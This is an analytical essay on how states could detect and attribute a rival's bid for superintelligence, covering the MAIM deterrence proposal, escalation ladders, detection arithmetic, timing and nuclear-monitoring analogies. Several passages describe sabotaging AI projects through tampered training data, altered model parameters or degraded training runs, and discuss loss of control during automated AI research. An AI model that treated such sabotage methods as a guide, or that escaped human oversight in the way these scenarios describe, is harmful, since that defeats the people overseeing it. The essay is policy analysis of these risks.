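# What a state must be able to detect and attribute for a red line against superintelligence to be credible

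## What a red line against superintelligence is

In international politics, a red line is a limit that one state declares and threatens to punish another for crossing. The limit may concern an act, such as using chemical weapons, or a capability, such as enriching uranium beyond a stated level. The threatened penalty may be force, sabotage or sanctions, or the state may deliberately leave it vague. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to, and a state that got it first and kept other states from getting it might come to dominate them. A bid for superintelligence is an attempt to do this. A red line against superintelligence is a warning by one state (the declaring state) that it will not let another (the rival) complete such a bid.

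The purpose of the warning is deterrence, which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as shaping how others perceive risk in order to influence what they do. Deterrence requires both a threat to punish a rival that crosses the line and an assurance that it will be left alone if it doesn't. The assurance gets less attention, but the threat is useless without it, because a rival that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back and some reason to hurry. Deterrence therefore depends on how much crossing the line raises the risk of punishment.

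Both the threat and the assurance depend on what the declaring state can detect. If it fails to detect a real bid in time to act (a missed bid), it cannot carry out the threat, and a rival that expects this may decide it can cross the line unpunished. If it mistakes ordinary work for a bid (a false alarm), it punishes a rival that stayed back, and rivals then have little reason to trust its assurances. Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new model design and fail to respond. A state can always miss fewer bids by acting on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms, so it can reduce both only by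 improving its ability to detect bids.

The declaring state will usually see only the bid's signatures, which are observable traces such as heat, power draw, construction or purchases. These signatures depend on how developers make AI models and what they do with them afterwards.

### How developers build and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set these parameters in a training run. A computer works through an enormous body of text, predicts each next fragment (a token, roughly three quarters of a word), measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Further rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. Training uses specialised chips, many of them designed by the American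 company Nvidia. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between chips.

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ of them per second, a thousand trillion, at a precision common in training. Because data centres hold chips of different makes and ages, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip that does twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The unit is rough because it ignores differences in memory and in how quickly chips exchange data, both of which matter for large training runs.

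A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token. The time a training run takes is then roughly

6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved in practice).

Training a hypothetical but realistic model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would require 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 25,000 H100s running at 40% of their nominal speed, this would take about six million seconds, or ten weeks. With 100,000 H100s, it would take under three weeks. Training at the frontier takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and this is the main reason anyone thinks an outsider could detect it.

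Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the model in the example needs about 10¹² FLOP for each token. The same 25,000 chips could in principle produce ten million tokens a second. Real systems produce far fewer, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But even a tenth of the theoretical rate would be enough to run 10,000 copies of the model, each writing 100 tokens a second.

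Those copies can work as AI agents instead of answering customers' questions. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. AI research consists largely of proposing a change to a model or a training method, writing the code, running an experiment, reading the result and trying again, and agents can do these things. The work is called AI-assisted research when people choose the questions and judge the answers, and automated AI research when AI systems do the whole job with little or no human work. Moving from AI-assisted to automated research does not require a new building and may not require new chips.

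### The proposal for mutual sabotage

The best-known case for a red line of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side strikes first because the other would strike back.

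Their premise, as summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, is that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals are worse off either way, so they have a reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that, in the first case, sole access to superhuman AI scientists might let a state develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including defences good enough to neutralise a rival's nuclear arsenal. Promises of peaceful use would not help much, because no rival could safely rely on them.

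The second part of the argument is that rivals have the means to act on that reason. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the means as a ladder:

- Espionage comes first. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage follows. An insider tampers with training data or with the model's parameters, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.
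- Overt cyberattacks hit the cooling of a data centre or the power plants that feed it.
- Physical strikes on data centres come next. The authors think that some leaders might contemplate them but would probably not need them.
- At the top are wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Espionage is the mildest step a state can take against a rival's project, and it is also how the state learns whether any further step is justified and what to target. To spoil a training run, a saboteur has to know where it is, when it is running and how to reach it, which is much more than knowing that a rival has ambitions.

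Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM describes how states would behave anyway, and that they are not advocating attacks. To reduce the risk of escalation, they recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance, build data centres away from cities, and find ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. Inspections could eventually supplement spying.

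Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the comparison with MAD is limited. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a project before it is finished, which they liken to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, meaning that sabotage can deter even if its victim never learns who did it. But the declaring state still has to attribute the project itself, by establishing who owns, directs and is responsible for it, to avoid attacking the wrong party.

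MAIM also needs a limit to enforce. "No superintelligence" is a poor one, because by the time a rival has crossed it, it may be too late to respond. "Artificial general intelligence", usually taken to mean AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, is no better. Hendrycks and Khoja call it a vacuous threshold that would not shape what a rival expects. They single out automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion when the research and development is fully autonomous rather than AI-assisted like today's. They consider this the most plausible route to dominance, because a state whose AI systems improve their own successors could pull away from a rival that had been only months behind. How fast that might happen is disputed. An intelligence recursion is also a plausible route to losing control, since people would oversee very little of the work.

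Drawing the line here makes sense, but it raises two difficulties. The first is that companies openly pursue automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier developers plan for it, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the prospect of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. Chinese companies talk in similar terms. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A line here would therefore conflict with the published plans of ordinary firms, probably including the declaring state's own.

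Second, it is hard to see when the line has been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one seems eager to test the threshold. That is a fair point about what a state has to announce, but it doesn't settle what the state has to observe. Everyone would know within minutes if a cyberattack took down the power grid, but outsiders would notice nothing if a company's AI agents took over the last tenth of its research from human staff.

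The proposal depends heavily on states being able to see one another's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think this visibility is sufficient for now, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground, and because security at most developers is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to get in. Barnett and Scher, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who would prefer an internationally agreed halt, accept that visibility is probably high at present. But they add that mutual sabotage is stable only while visibility remains high, and that it might not. They also point out that security has to be strong enough to keep models out of the hands of terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to look in and interfere. Nobody has shown that developers could keep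 security at that level, or that they would want to. Arnold thinks MAIM could work, but only once its supporters have closed the gaps in how states would observe one another. Wildeford is more pessimistic in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

### No state has declared such a line

By early December 2026 no government had formally announced that it would use force or sabotage to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence. Perhaps the closest statement came from Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, who told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (*AI becomes the new arms race*, 2026). But Gao was speaking for a think tank, and he named neither a threshold nor a penalty. He proposed open-source AI as the remedy.

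The most explicit American text also comes from a think tank. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes wants the United States to prepare for the possibility that China reaches artificial general intelligence first, with options ranging from cyberattack and physical infiltration to military strikes on data centres. These options cover much of the MAIM ladder, but they are advice that the US government has not adopted.

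Official statements have been milder. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary said that people should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. Four days before Trump's remarks, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. That is strong language from such a source, but the article did not call for slowing down or for stopping anyone else. American policy is also unfinished. According to *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), the president has given a task force under the director of national intelligence 120 days to recommend what the federal government should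 do about advanced AI.

A limit can exist without being declared. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, governments would act against a threatening project whether or not they had announced a limit. But a rival has to guess where an undeclared limit lies, which weakens both the assurance and the threat. A state that announces a limit will need a way to know when another state has crossed it.

### Five questions about any signature

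Suppose a declaring state is considering a trace, such as a new data centre with its own power station, as evidence of a bid for superintelligence. Whether the trace can support a red line depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can the declaring state detect it? A trace that the rival can hide cheaply is of little use, however much it would reveal.
2. Can the declaring state tell it apart from innocent activity? The same building might be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of agents on AI research.
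3. Can the declaring state attribute it? A company from one country may rent chips in a second country from an owner in a third. Its government may be directing the work, tolerating it or unaware of it.
4. Does the trace appear in time? The declaring state has to confirm what it has found, decide what to do and act, all before the point at which sabotage would no longer stop the bid. A sign that arrives a week before that point may be accurate and still worthless.
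5. Can the declaring state show it to others? Allies and its own public may want evidence before they support an attack. The rival also has to believe that the declaring state can see it. A spy's report may convince a president, but publishing it could cost the spy's life and close off the source.

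## What the declaring state must know, and how surely

Before announcing a red line, a state has to choose what will trigger its response. Four triggers come up repeatedly in the debate, and they occur at different stages of a bid for superintelligence.

| Trigger | What the declaring state must observe | How early it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Building a very large data centre | Construction, power supply, deliveries of chips, and who owns the site | Earliest: the building goes up many months before anyone can train a model in it |
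| A training run above a compute limit | How many chips are working on one job, how fast and for how long | Weeks or months before the model is finished, and before anyone knows what it can do |
| Automated AI research | What the chips are computing, and how much of the research people still do | Late: estimates of the time left before superintelligence run from days to years |
| Deployment of a superintelligent system | The system's abilities, or their effects on the world | Too late for sabotage to prevent the bid |

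Earlier triggers tend to be easier to see, but they are weaker evidence of a bid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Refining MAIM* (2025), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line itself. A rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the declaring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate clearly where it is.

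A limit on data centres is easy to monitor, but it meets the first condition only as long as nobody can build superintelligence in smaller or scattered facilities. A limit on training runs is easy to communicate, because it can be a single number of operations, but that number is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. MIRI points out, for example, that even developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve substantially after its main training run, through further training or better software for planning and using tools. A company can also get closer to automated AI research without aiming at it, because a model built to be an excellent programmer will probably be better at AI research too.

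A red line at automated AI research is much closer to what the declaring state fears, but much harder to monitor. Hendrycks has said that an intelligence recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI answers that a state that waits until capable automated researchers are at work is reacting about as late as it can. Very little would then separate an acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. MIRI would rather draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

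All these triggers are matters of degree, so a rival can advance in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. Unlike a nuclear launch, gradual progress towards superintelligence has no clear moment of crossing. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about MAIM, describes how a country might add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that its rival never sees the sudden change that would prompt it to step in. The same could happen with research, as AI agents take over a little more of it each quarter.

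A numerical limit would define exactly when the line was crossed, but that precision would be of limited practical use. A state that drew its line at 10²⁷ FLOP would have to be willing to sabotage a training run of 1.01 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and few rivals would believe that it would do so.

### When a rival would hold back

How well does the declaring state have to see for its threat to work? A simple model, invented purely for illustration, gives a feel for the answer. A rival is deciding whether to make a bid or abstain, and five quantities matter:

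- G is what the rival gains from a successful bid.
- L is what it loses if the declaring state strikes.
- A is what it costs the rival to give the project up.
- p is the chance that the declaring state stops a bid in time.
- q is the chance that the declaring state mistakenly strikes a rival that has abstained.

If the rival bids, it can expect (1 − p)G − pL. If it abstains, it pays A for certain and still runs the risk of a mistaken strike, so it can expect −A − qL. It therefore abstains when

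(p − q)L ≥ (1 − p)G + A.

The term p − q is the extra risk of punishment from crossing the line. Missed bids lower p and false alarms raise q, so both errors reduce the difference. If p is no greater than q, no threat is large enough to deter.

Suppose first that a state is no worse off for giving up the project (A = 0). If the declaring state stops 90% of bids and mistakenly strikes 5% of abstainers, the loss from a strike must be at least 0.12G to deter bids. If it stops only half of bids and strikes a fifth of abstainers, the loss must be at least 1.67G, about fourteen times as much. Even a loss of 0.12G may be hard to inflict. If the prize is lasting dominance over every other country, the loss of a few data centres may amount to less than 12% of its value.

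The probability p also depends on whether the declaring state decides to act and whether the sabotage works. If the state notices 90% of bids in time, acts on 80% of those and succeeds in 70% of its attempts, p is only about 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues rest much of their case on sabotage being relatively easy, which critics doubt. MIRI observes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that a developer who discovers tampering can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Delaney, by contrast, argues that computing power is still very concentrated, and that protecting it would take so much time and money that the rival might lose its lead anyway.

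The cost of giving up, A, causes the most trouble. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, objected that a state which halts its AI development loses essentially what it would lose in an attack, namely the programme. In the model this means A = L, and the condition becomes

(p − q − 1)L ≥ (1 − p)G.

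The left-hand side is negative unless p is exactly 1 and q is exactly 0, while the right-hand side is never negative. So only perfect detection can be good enough, however large the loss, because a rival that will lose the programme either way may as well risk crossing the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on. The rival's opponents can step up their interference gradually, which shows how worried they are. The rival then has to spend resources on protecting its project that it could have spent on research. If it ignores all this and refuses to talk, its intentions become clear. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state would press on against such a response whatever the consequences.

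Their other reply seems to me the stronger one in the terms of the model, since it attacks the assumption that A = L.

The threat is tied to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so the rival can avoid it by switching to safer methods and keep the rest of its AI industry. In that case, A might be only a fraction of L. If A is a tenth of L, the loss needed is 0.13G with the better detection (p = 0.9, q = 0.05) and 2.5G with the worse (p = 0.5, q = 0.2). If A is half of L, the loss needed is 0.29G with the better detection, and no loss is enough with the worse.

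However, a narrow red line is harder to monitor. If the line forbids only automated AI research, the rival gives up little, but the declaring state has to distinguish one use of a data centre from another, which lowers p and raises q. A ban on very large data centres makes violations easier to detect but requires the rival to give up far more.

The declaring state could instead raise L by threatening things unrelated to AI. In MIRI's terms, it would be moving from deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which leaves the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. Punishment carries a greater risk of escalation.

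A also depends on how the declaring state behaves. If it keeps racing, a rival that abstains gives up its project and may also be dominated. Delaney expects China would provoke the United States if it sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, but thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself. A red line may therefore be credible only if it also binds the state that declares it.

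Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the sequence, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then delays American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

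### How confident the declaring state has to be

The declaring state has its own calculation to make. Let W be the cost of a mistaken attack and D the value of stopping a real bid. If its confidence that the project is a bid is c, an attack brings an expected benefit of cD and an expected cost of (1 − c)W. Attacking is worthwhile only when

c > W/(W + D).

Each rung of the escalation ladder has its own confidence threshold. If a mistaken cyber operation, quiet and reversible, would do a ninth as much harm as stopping a real bid would do good, the state should act at any confidence above 10%. If a mistaken missile strike on a nuclear-armed country would do three times as much harm as stopping a bid would do good, the state should wait until it is more than 75% confident. These thresholds assume that the attack would work. If it might fail, the expected benefit is smaller and the state needs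 to be surer.

People who disagree about MAIM often disagree about W and D. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that advanced AI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against them. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and cut their control systems off from outside networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the actual attack. If Fearon is right, a state with nuclear weapons could survive a rival's success, which would make D smaller. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that W is large even for cyberattacks, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

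In a crisis, though, the outcome depends on what leaders believe. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that a leader who fears a disarming strike may attack to prevent it even if such a strike is technically impossible. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, lists what affects the risk of a preventive attack, meaning an attack on a state now because it is expected to be more dangerous later. A RAND paper on the same question, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, rates the risk highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think change will be rapid and whoever is first will stay ahead. Officials who take superintelligence most seriously would therefore be willing to act on the weakest evidence.

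### How far one signal goes

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change analysts' confidence. Suppose that, before looking closely, analysts think there is a 5% chance that a certain kind of project is a bid. A signal, perhaps an unusual pattern of power use, appears in 80% of real bids (its hit rate) and in 10% of innocent projects (its false-alarm rate). These numbers are also made up, and measured detection rates for particular signatures come later.

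Of 1,000 such projects, 50 would be bids, and the signal would appear in 40 of them. It would also appear in 95 of the 950 innocent projects. Of the 135 projects that show the signal, only 40, or about 30%, would be bids. Most would be innocent, even though the signal is eight times as likely to appear in a bid, because innocent projects are so much more common.

A second signal of the same quality, independent of the first, raises the chance of a bid to 77%. In the example above, one signal would be enough for the cyber operation, and two would be just enough for the missile strike. If the first signal does not appear, the chance of a bid falls from 5% to about 1%, which is useful for reassurance.

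Independent signals are hard to find. A large, innocent cloud-computing project, for example, would involve both bulk purchases of chips and the construction of a power station. If half of the innocent projects that buy chips in bulk also build a power station, seeing both would raise the analysts' confidence only to 40%. To be more confident, they would need a different kind of evidence, such as a human source who knows what the chips are for.

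The result is just as sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If 40% of innocent projects showed each signal instead of 10%, two independent signals would raise the chance of a bid to only 17%. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely intertwined and often function identically. Telling them apart would require intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets.

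Analysts also have to guess the initial 5%, because no state has a record of past bids from which to calculate it. An analyst who started at 1% would reach 39% after the same two signals, while one who started at 20% would reach 94%. Two competent agencies could therefore give their president opposite advice from the same evidence.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who co-wrote the 2025 RAND commentary, finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about another country's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The arithmetic gives this doubt a good deal of support for missile strikes, but less for quiet cyber operations, which a state might reasonably begin at 30% confidence or even lower. But those operations are the attacks least likely to stop a determined rival, and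 Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

### Whether there is time

Evidence also has to arrive early enough to use. The timing condition is

time to detect + time to assess + time to decide + time to act ≤ time from the first signature to the crossing.

The main advantage of drawing the line well short of superintelligence is that the declaring state has some extra time after the line is crossed, because sabotage can still stop the bid.

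Suppose a state needs four weeks to notice a signature, six to work out what it means, two to agree on a response and four to carry it out, for a total of 16 weeks. The training run in the earlier example, on 25,000 H100s, lasted ten weeks. A state that first noticed the project when training began would be too late to interrupt the run, but one that had watched the data centre being built might have a year or more.

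For automated AI research, the available time is in dispute. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that an intelligence recursion might be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would be plenty, and that states could agree on earlier lines if that proved too little. Delaney argues that sabotage is both necessary and possible only if progress takes months to years. If progress is very fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is very slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead for China to need to attack.

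The timing condition also conflicts with the need for confidence. Waiting for a second signal might raise confidence from 30% to 77%, but it could take weeks that the state doesn't have. The state can save some time by preparing in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and Delaney suggests that those who favour MAIM should draw up contingency plans for leaders who suddenly decide to halt a rival's project. The most extreme plan would start automatically when certain signals appeared, a possibility that Arnold mentions in AI Frontiers. This would save the most time, but any false alarm would trigger an attack.

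### The pressure to strike first

Arnold considers a frightened superpower that has some evidence its rival is on the verge of a breakthrough. It can wait for better information or attack. His account of the errors implies four outcomes.

| | The rival is making a bid | The rival is not making a bid |
|---|---|---|
| **The declaring state attacks** | It may stop or delay the bid, at the risk of retaliation | False alarm: an unprovoked attack, with retaliation and escalation likely to follow |
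| **The declaring state waits** | Missed bid: the rival gets superintelligence first and comes to dominate | No harm done, and more time to learn the truth |

Both errors could be disastrous, but a government that believes it is about to be dominated for good may prefer a war it might survive. In the earlier formula, D is then so large that almost any evidence is enough.

The rival can work this out as well. Arnold describes how the reasoning could reinforce itself. Each side thinks the other will attack if it believes its opponent is close to superintelligence, so each thinks it had better attack first, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way. This can happen even if neither is making a bid for superintelligence, as long as each thinks the other might believe it is.

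Rehman and colleagues had a similar fear. They expected each side to study the other with near-paranoid intensity because no one could tell when the critical moment had come, and they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone struck could then prevent the strike, so the threat would fail in the case that mattered most.

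Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that without MAIM, states would be left with unstructured pre-emption, whereas agreed escalation ladders and inspections would at least give them ways to warn each other and back down. This is a reasonable answer about the underlying danger, but it works less well for the period before any ladder or inspection exists, when a state's public threat to strike gives its rival another reason to expect an attack. MIRI also points out that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win the declaring state the right to inspect, but without inspections that state may be unable to monitor the line on which the threat depends.

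### What formal work on preventive war adds

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in nuclear weapons programmes. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modelled a state that can invest in military power and an opponent that might attack to prevent it. If the opponent can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the threat of a preventive war deters any large, rapid shift in power. If the investment can go unnoticed, the state is tempted to invest in secret and present its opponent with a fait accompli. The opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of any investment.

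In the illustrative model, perfect visibility means p = 1 and q = 0, and any loss at least as large as A is then enough to deter. When visibility is less than perfect, Debs and Monteiro's model produces both missed bids and false alarms, even though neither side is foolish or careless. Governments do go to war over weapons programmes that turn out not to exist, as the United States and its allies did in Iraq in 2003.

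Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, added time. In their model, one state works on a bomb while another gets an imperfect view of its efforts and progress. Unless the two strike a deal, the observer watches and attacks only when success seems imminent. The outcome depends on when the programme happens to make progress and when the observer happens to find out. It can be a bomb that takes the observer by surprise, a crisis over mere suspicions, or a "mistaken" war.

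Waiting until the last moment makes sense if the last stage is slow and visible. Waiting gives a state more time to learn and keeps it from attacking projects that would have failed on their own. With an intelligence recursion, the last stage might be the fastest and the hardest to see. If so, a state that followed the nuclear practice of waiting would miss more bids for superintelligence, and attacking earlier to avoid this would lead to more mistaken attacks.

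Better intelligence does not always help, either. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe found that improved intelligence, sabotage and the ability to attack could all have counterintuitive effects, and that a policy meant to discourage one would-be nuclear state could encourage another. They concluded that governments should judge each policy by its likely effect on each such state.

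RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) has since applied game theory directly to the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI. Root starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The two countries' economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both choose sabotage. Root then adds AI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate in such games. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

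Results like these depend on payoffs that no one has measured. Still, in Root's equilibrium states continually sabotage each other, which is quite different from the restraint that MAIM is meant to produce.

### Whether a vague line is enough

The declaring state may not need to be able to say exactly when a rival has crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja note that laws often use words such as "reasonable" without defining them and still govern how people behave. They think tax law is particularly fragile because it tries to be precise. Delaney gives a military example. It is unclear exactly what a Russian aircraft or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that incursions would always go unpunished.

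A deliberately vague line helps against salami slicing. If the rival doesn't know which small step will bring a response, it can't safely stop just short of the limit, and may leave a margin. The declaring state also doesn't have to choose between attacking over a trivial violation and admitting that it was bluffing. Even an unexplained line can become clearer as the state enforces it. Delaney suggests that a state could start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, so that the rival learns where the limit is while there is still time to negotiate.

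But NATO's air defences can detect the aircraft. Everyone involved has a fairly good idea of the facts, and the vagueness is about what the alliance will do. With AI, the facts themselves may be unclear, which is a much less useful kind of ambiguity. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, regards it as the main danger of the period before artificial general intelligence, because states that are unsure of one another's abilities and intentions are liable to miscalculate. She suggests that a faster but more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security.

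A vague line also weakens the assurance, much as an undeclared one does, because it raises the rival's estimate of q even if the declaring state never makes a mistake. Small-scale sabotage is an imperfect signal for similar reasons, since the developer may blame an unexplained training failure on a software bug or the wrong country.

### Relying on resilience instead

Some analysts conclude that the United States should depend less on stopping bids and more on being able to withstand them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) mainly propose making the American AI industry more resilient to attack and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. They were inspired by the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the technology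 develops and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr has a similar proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and would prepare its infrastructure and population for the harm that AI might do. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to be much better at some things than others, so that no single moment would give either side total dominance. If so, the absence of a clear crossing makes a red line harder to enforce, but it should also reassure anyone who fears that one side will suddenly dominate.

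Resilience lowers both D and G. A state that can survive a rival's success gains less by preventing it, so it can afford to wait for stronger evidence, and the rival has less to gain by trying. This would ease the pressure to strike first more directly than any improvement in surveillance. But resilience depends on defences that nobody has tested against superintelligent attackers. It also does little about the risk that a rival loses control of its own system, which is half of the reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for stopping a bid.

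Mazarr's resilience measures include hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, which would make American projects harder for China to monitor as well as to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily protected race would invite panic. Mazarr still calls for the greatest possible knowledge of AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and expects that intelligence on AI will eventually matter more than reporting on foreign militaries.

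## How nuclear enrichment and nuclear tests are detected

Governments have watched one another for signs of nuclear weapons since the 1940s. They had strong reasons to do it well, and more than once they attacked based on what they believed they had found. Their record is the best guide to how well a state can monitor a project its rival wants to hide.

Outsiders can look for production of the explosive material or for a test of the finished bomb. Producing the material is the hardest step, while designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple, according to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A bomb can also be assembled in a small laboratory (Allison and Herzog 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). Monitors have therefore concentrated on the material.

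### From ore to weapon-grade uranium

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the lighter form (isotope) that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapon-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms inside nuclear reactors.

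Miners dig up uranium ore, and mills concentrate it into a powder. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. The gas goes into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the axis. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many of them into cascades, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. Early centrifuges need 30 to 40 stages to reach weapon grade.

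Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares a centrifuge plant to a pump, which can lift a lot of water a little way uphill or a little water a long way. In the same way, one plant can enrich a lot of uranium slightly, for a reactor, or a little uranium greatly, for a bomb. The formula is

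separative work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

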